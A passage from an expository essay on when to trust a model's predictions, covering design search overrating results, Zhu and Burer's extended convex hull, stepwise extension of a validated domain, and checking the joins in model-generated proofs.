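A cautious rule is to use a model's predictions only where people have tested the model. This is especially important when engineers use a computer to search for the design with the best predicted result, because the search tends to select designs that the model overrates. Suppose that 1,000 alloys all have a true strength of 100, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be about 116, though that alloy's true strength is still 100.

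*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) compares ways of keeping such a search close to the data. The simplest is to keep each quantity between its lowest and highest values in the training data. But if the data contain only hot, dry days and cold, wet ones, this rule also allows hot, wet days. The convex hull of the data excludes most of those, but it can be too strict when the data have many dimensions. Some engineers therefore enlarge the hull by a fixed margin, while others train a second model to recognize outliers.

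Zhu and Burer propose applying the hull to the inputs and the answer together. Suppose measurements at 0, 1 and 2 gave results of 0, 1 and 4. The ordinary hull allows any prediction at 1.5, because 1.5 is between 0 and 2. The extended hull allows only predictions between 2.5 and 3, so it would reject a prediction of 5. In their tests, the extended hull usually brought the predicted value of the chosen design closer to its true value than the other rules did.

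Hull calculations can be slow with large data sets, but a bigger drawback is that the extended hull rejects every prediction better than the best measured result, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it. A laboratory looking for a record-breaking alloy would have to drop or loosen this rule. None of these rules protects against a change in something nobody recorded. If a supplier's metal contains a new impurity, an alloy in the middle of the validated domain can still break.

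### Extending the domain by checked steps

A laboratory can also test the model slightly beyond the domain, extend the domain if the model does well, and repeat. Lee and colleagues' addition model reached 100-digit numbers in similarly small steps, although nobody checked its answers along the way.

Norton's account suggests a way to choose the tests. He recommends moving the risk from a form of reasoning, which is hard to assess in general, to a particular fact that people can investigate. An engineer can use X-ray measurements to check whether the alloy keeps the same crystal structure at higher temperatures, instead of asking whether a model extrapolates well to them. If the structure stays the same, the engineer has a better reason to expect that the alloy's strength will keep changing gradually.

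Testing becomes expensive if each extension has to meet a strict standard. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 tests without a mistake. Ten extensions would take 2,990 tests, or about $1.5 million at $500 each. A domain with 50 features can also be extended in 100 directions, even if only one feature changes at a time.

The rule fails if something changes abruptly between one step and the next, as water does when it freezes at 0°C. It also requires test cases just beyond the edge, which are not always available. For example, meteorologists cannot create a slightly stronger cyclone to test a model.

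### Checking the joins between known parts

When an output combines standard methods, a reviewer can concentrate on the places where it switches from one method to another. At each switch, the reviewer checks whether the conditions of the borrowed result hold and whether both sources use their terms in the same sense. Checking the conditions would have caught the sum of −1.

Checking only the joins between parts saves a lot of work if the parts form a chain, since ten parts then have only nine joins. But if any part might affect any other, there are 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to consider. The reviewer also has to find the joins, and a model's citations may not help. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games proof irrelevant.

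Checking only a sample of an output's joins gives weak evidence about that output. If a proof has 30 joins and one is faulty, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a one in three chance of finding it. Sampling is better for estimating how often a model makes faulty joins. If reviewers check one random join in each of 300 similar proofs and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the joins are faulty. But at a rate of 1 per cent, a proof with 30 joins would have only a 74 per cent chance of having no faulty joins.
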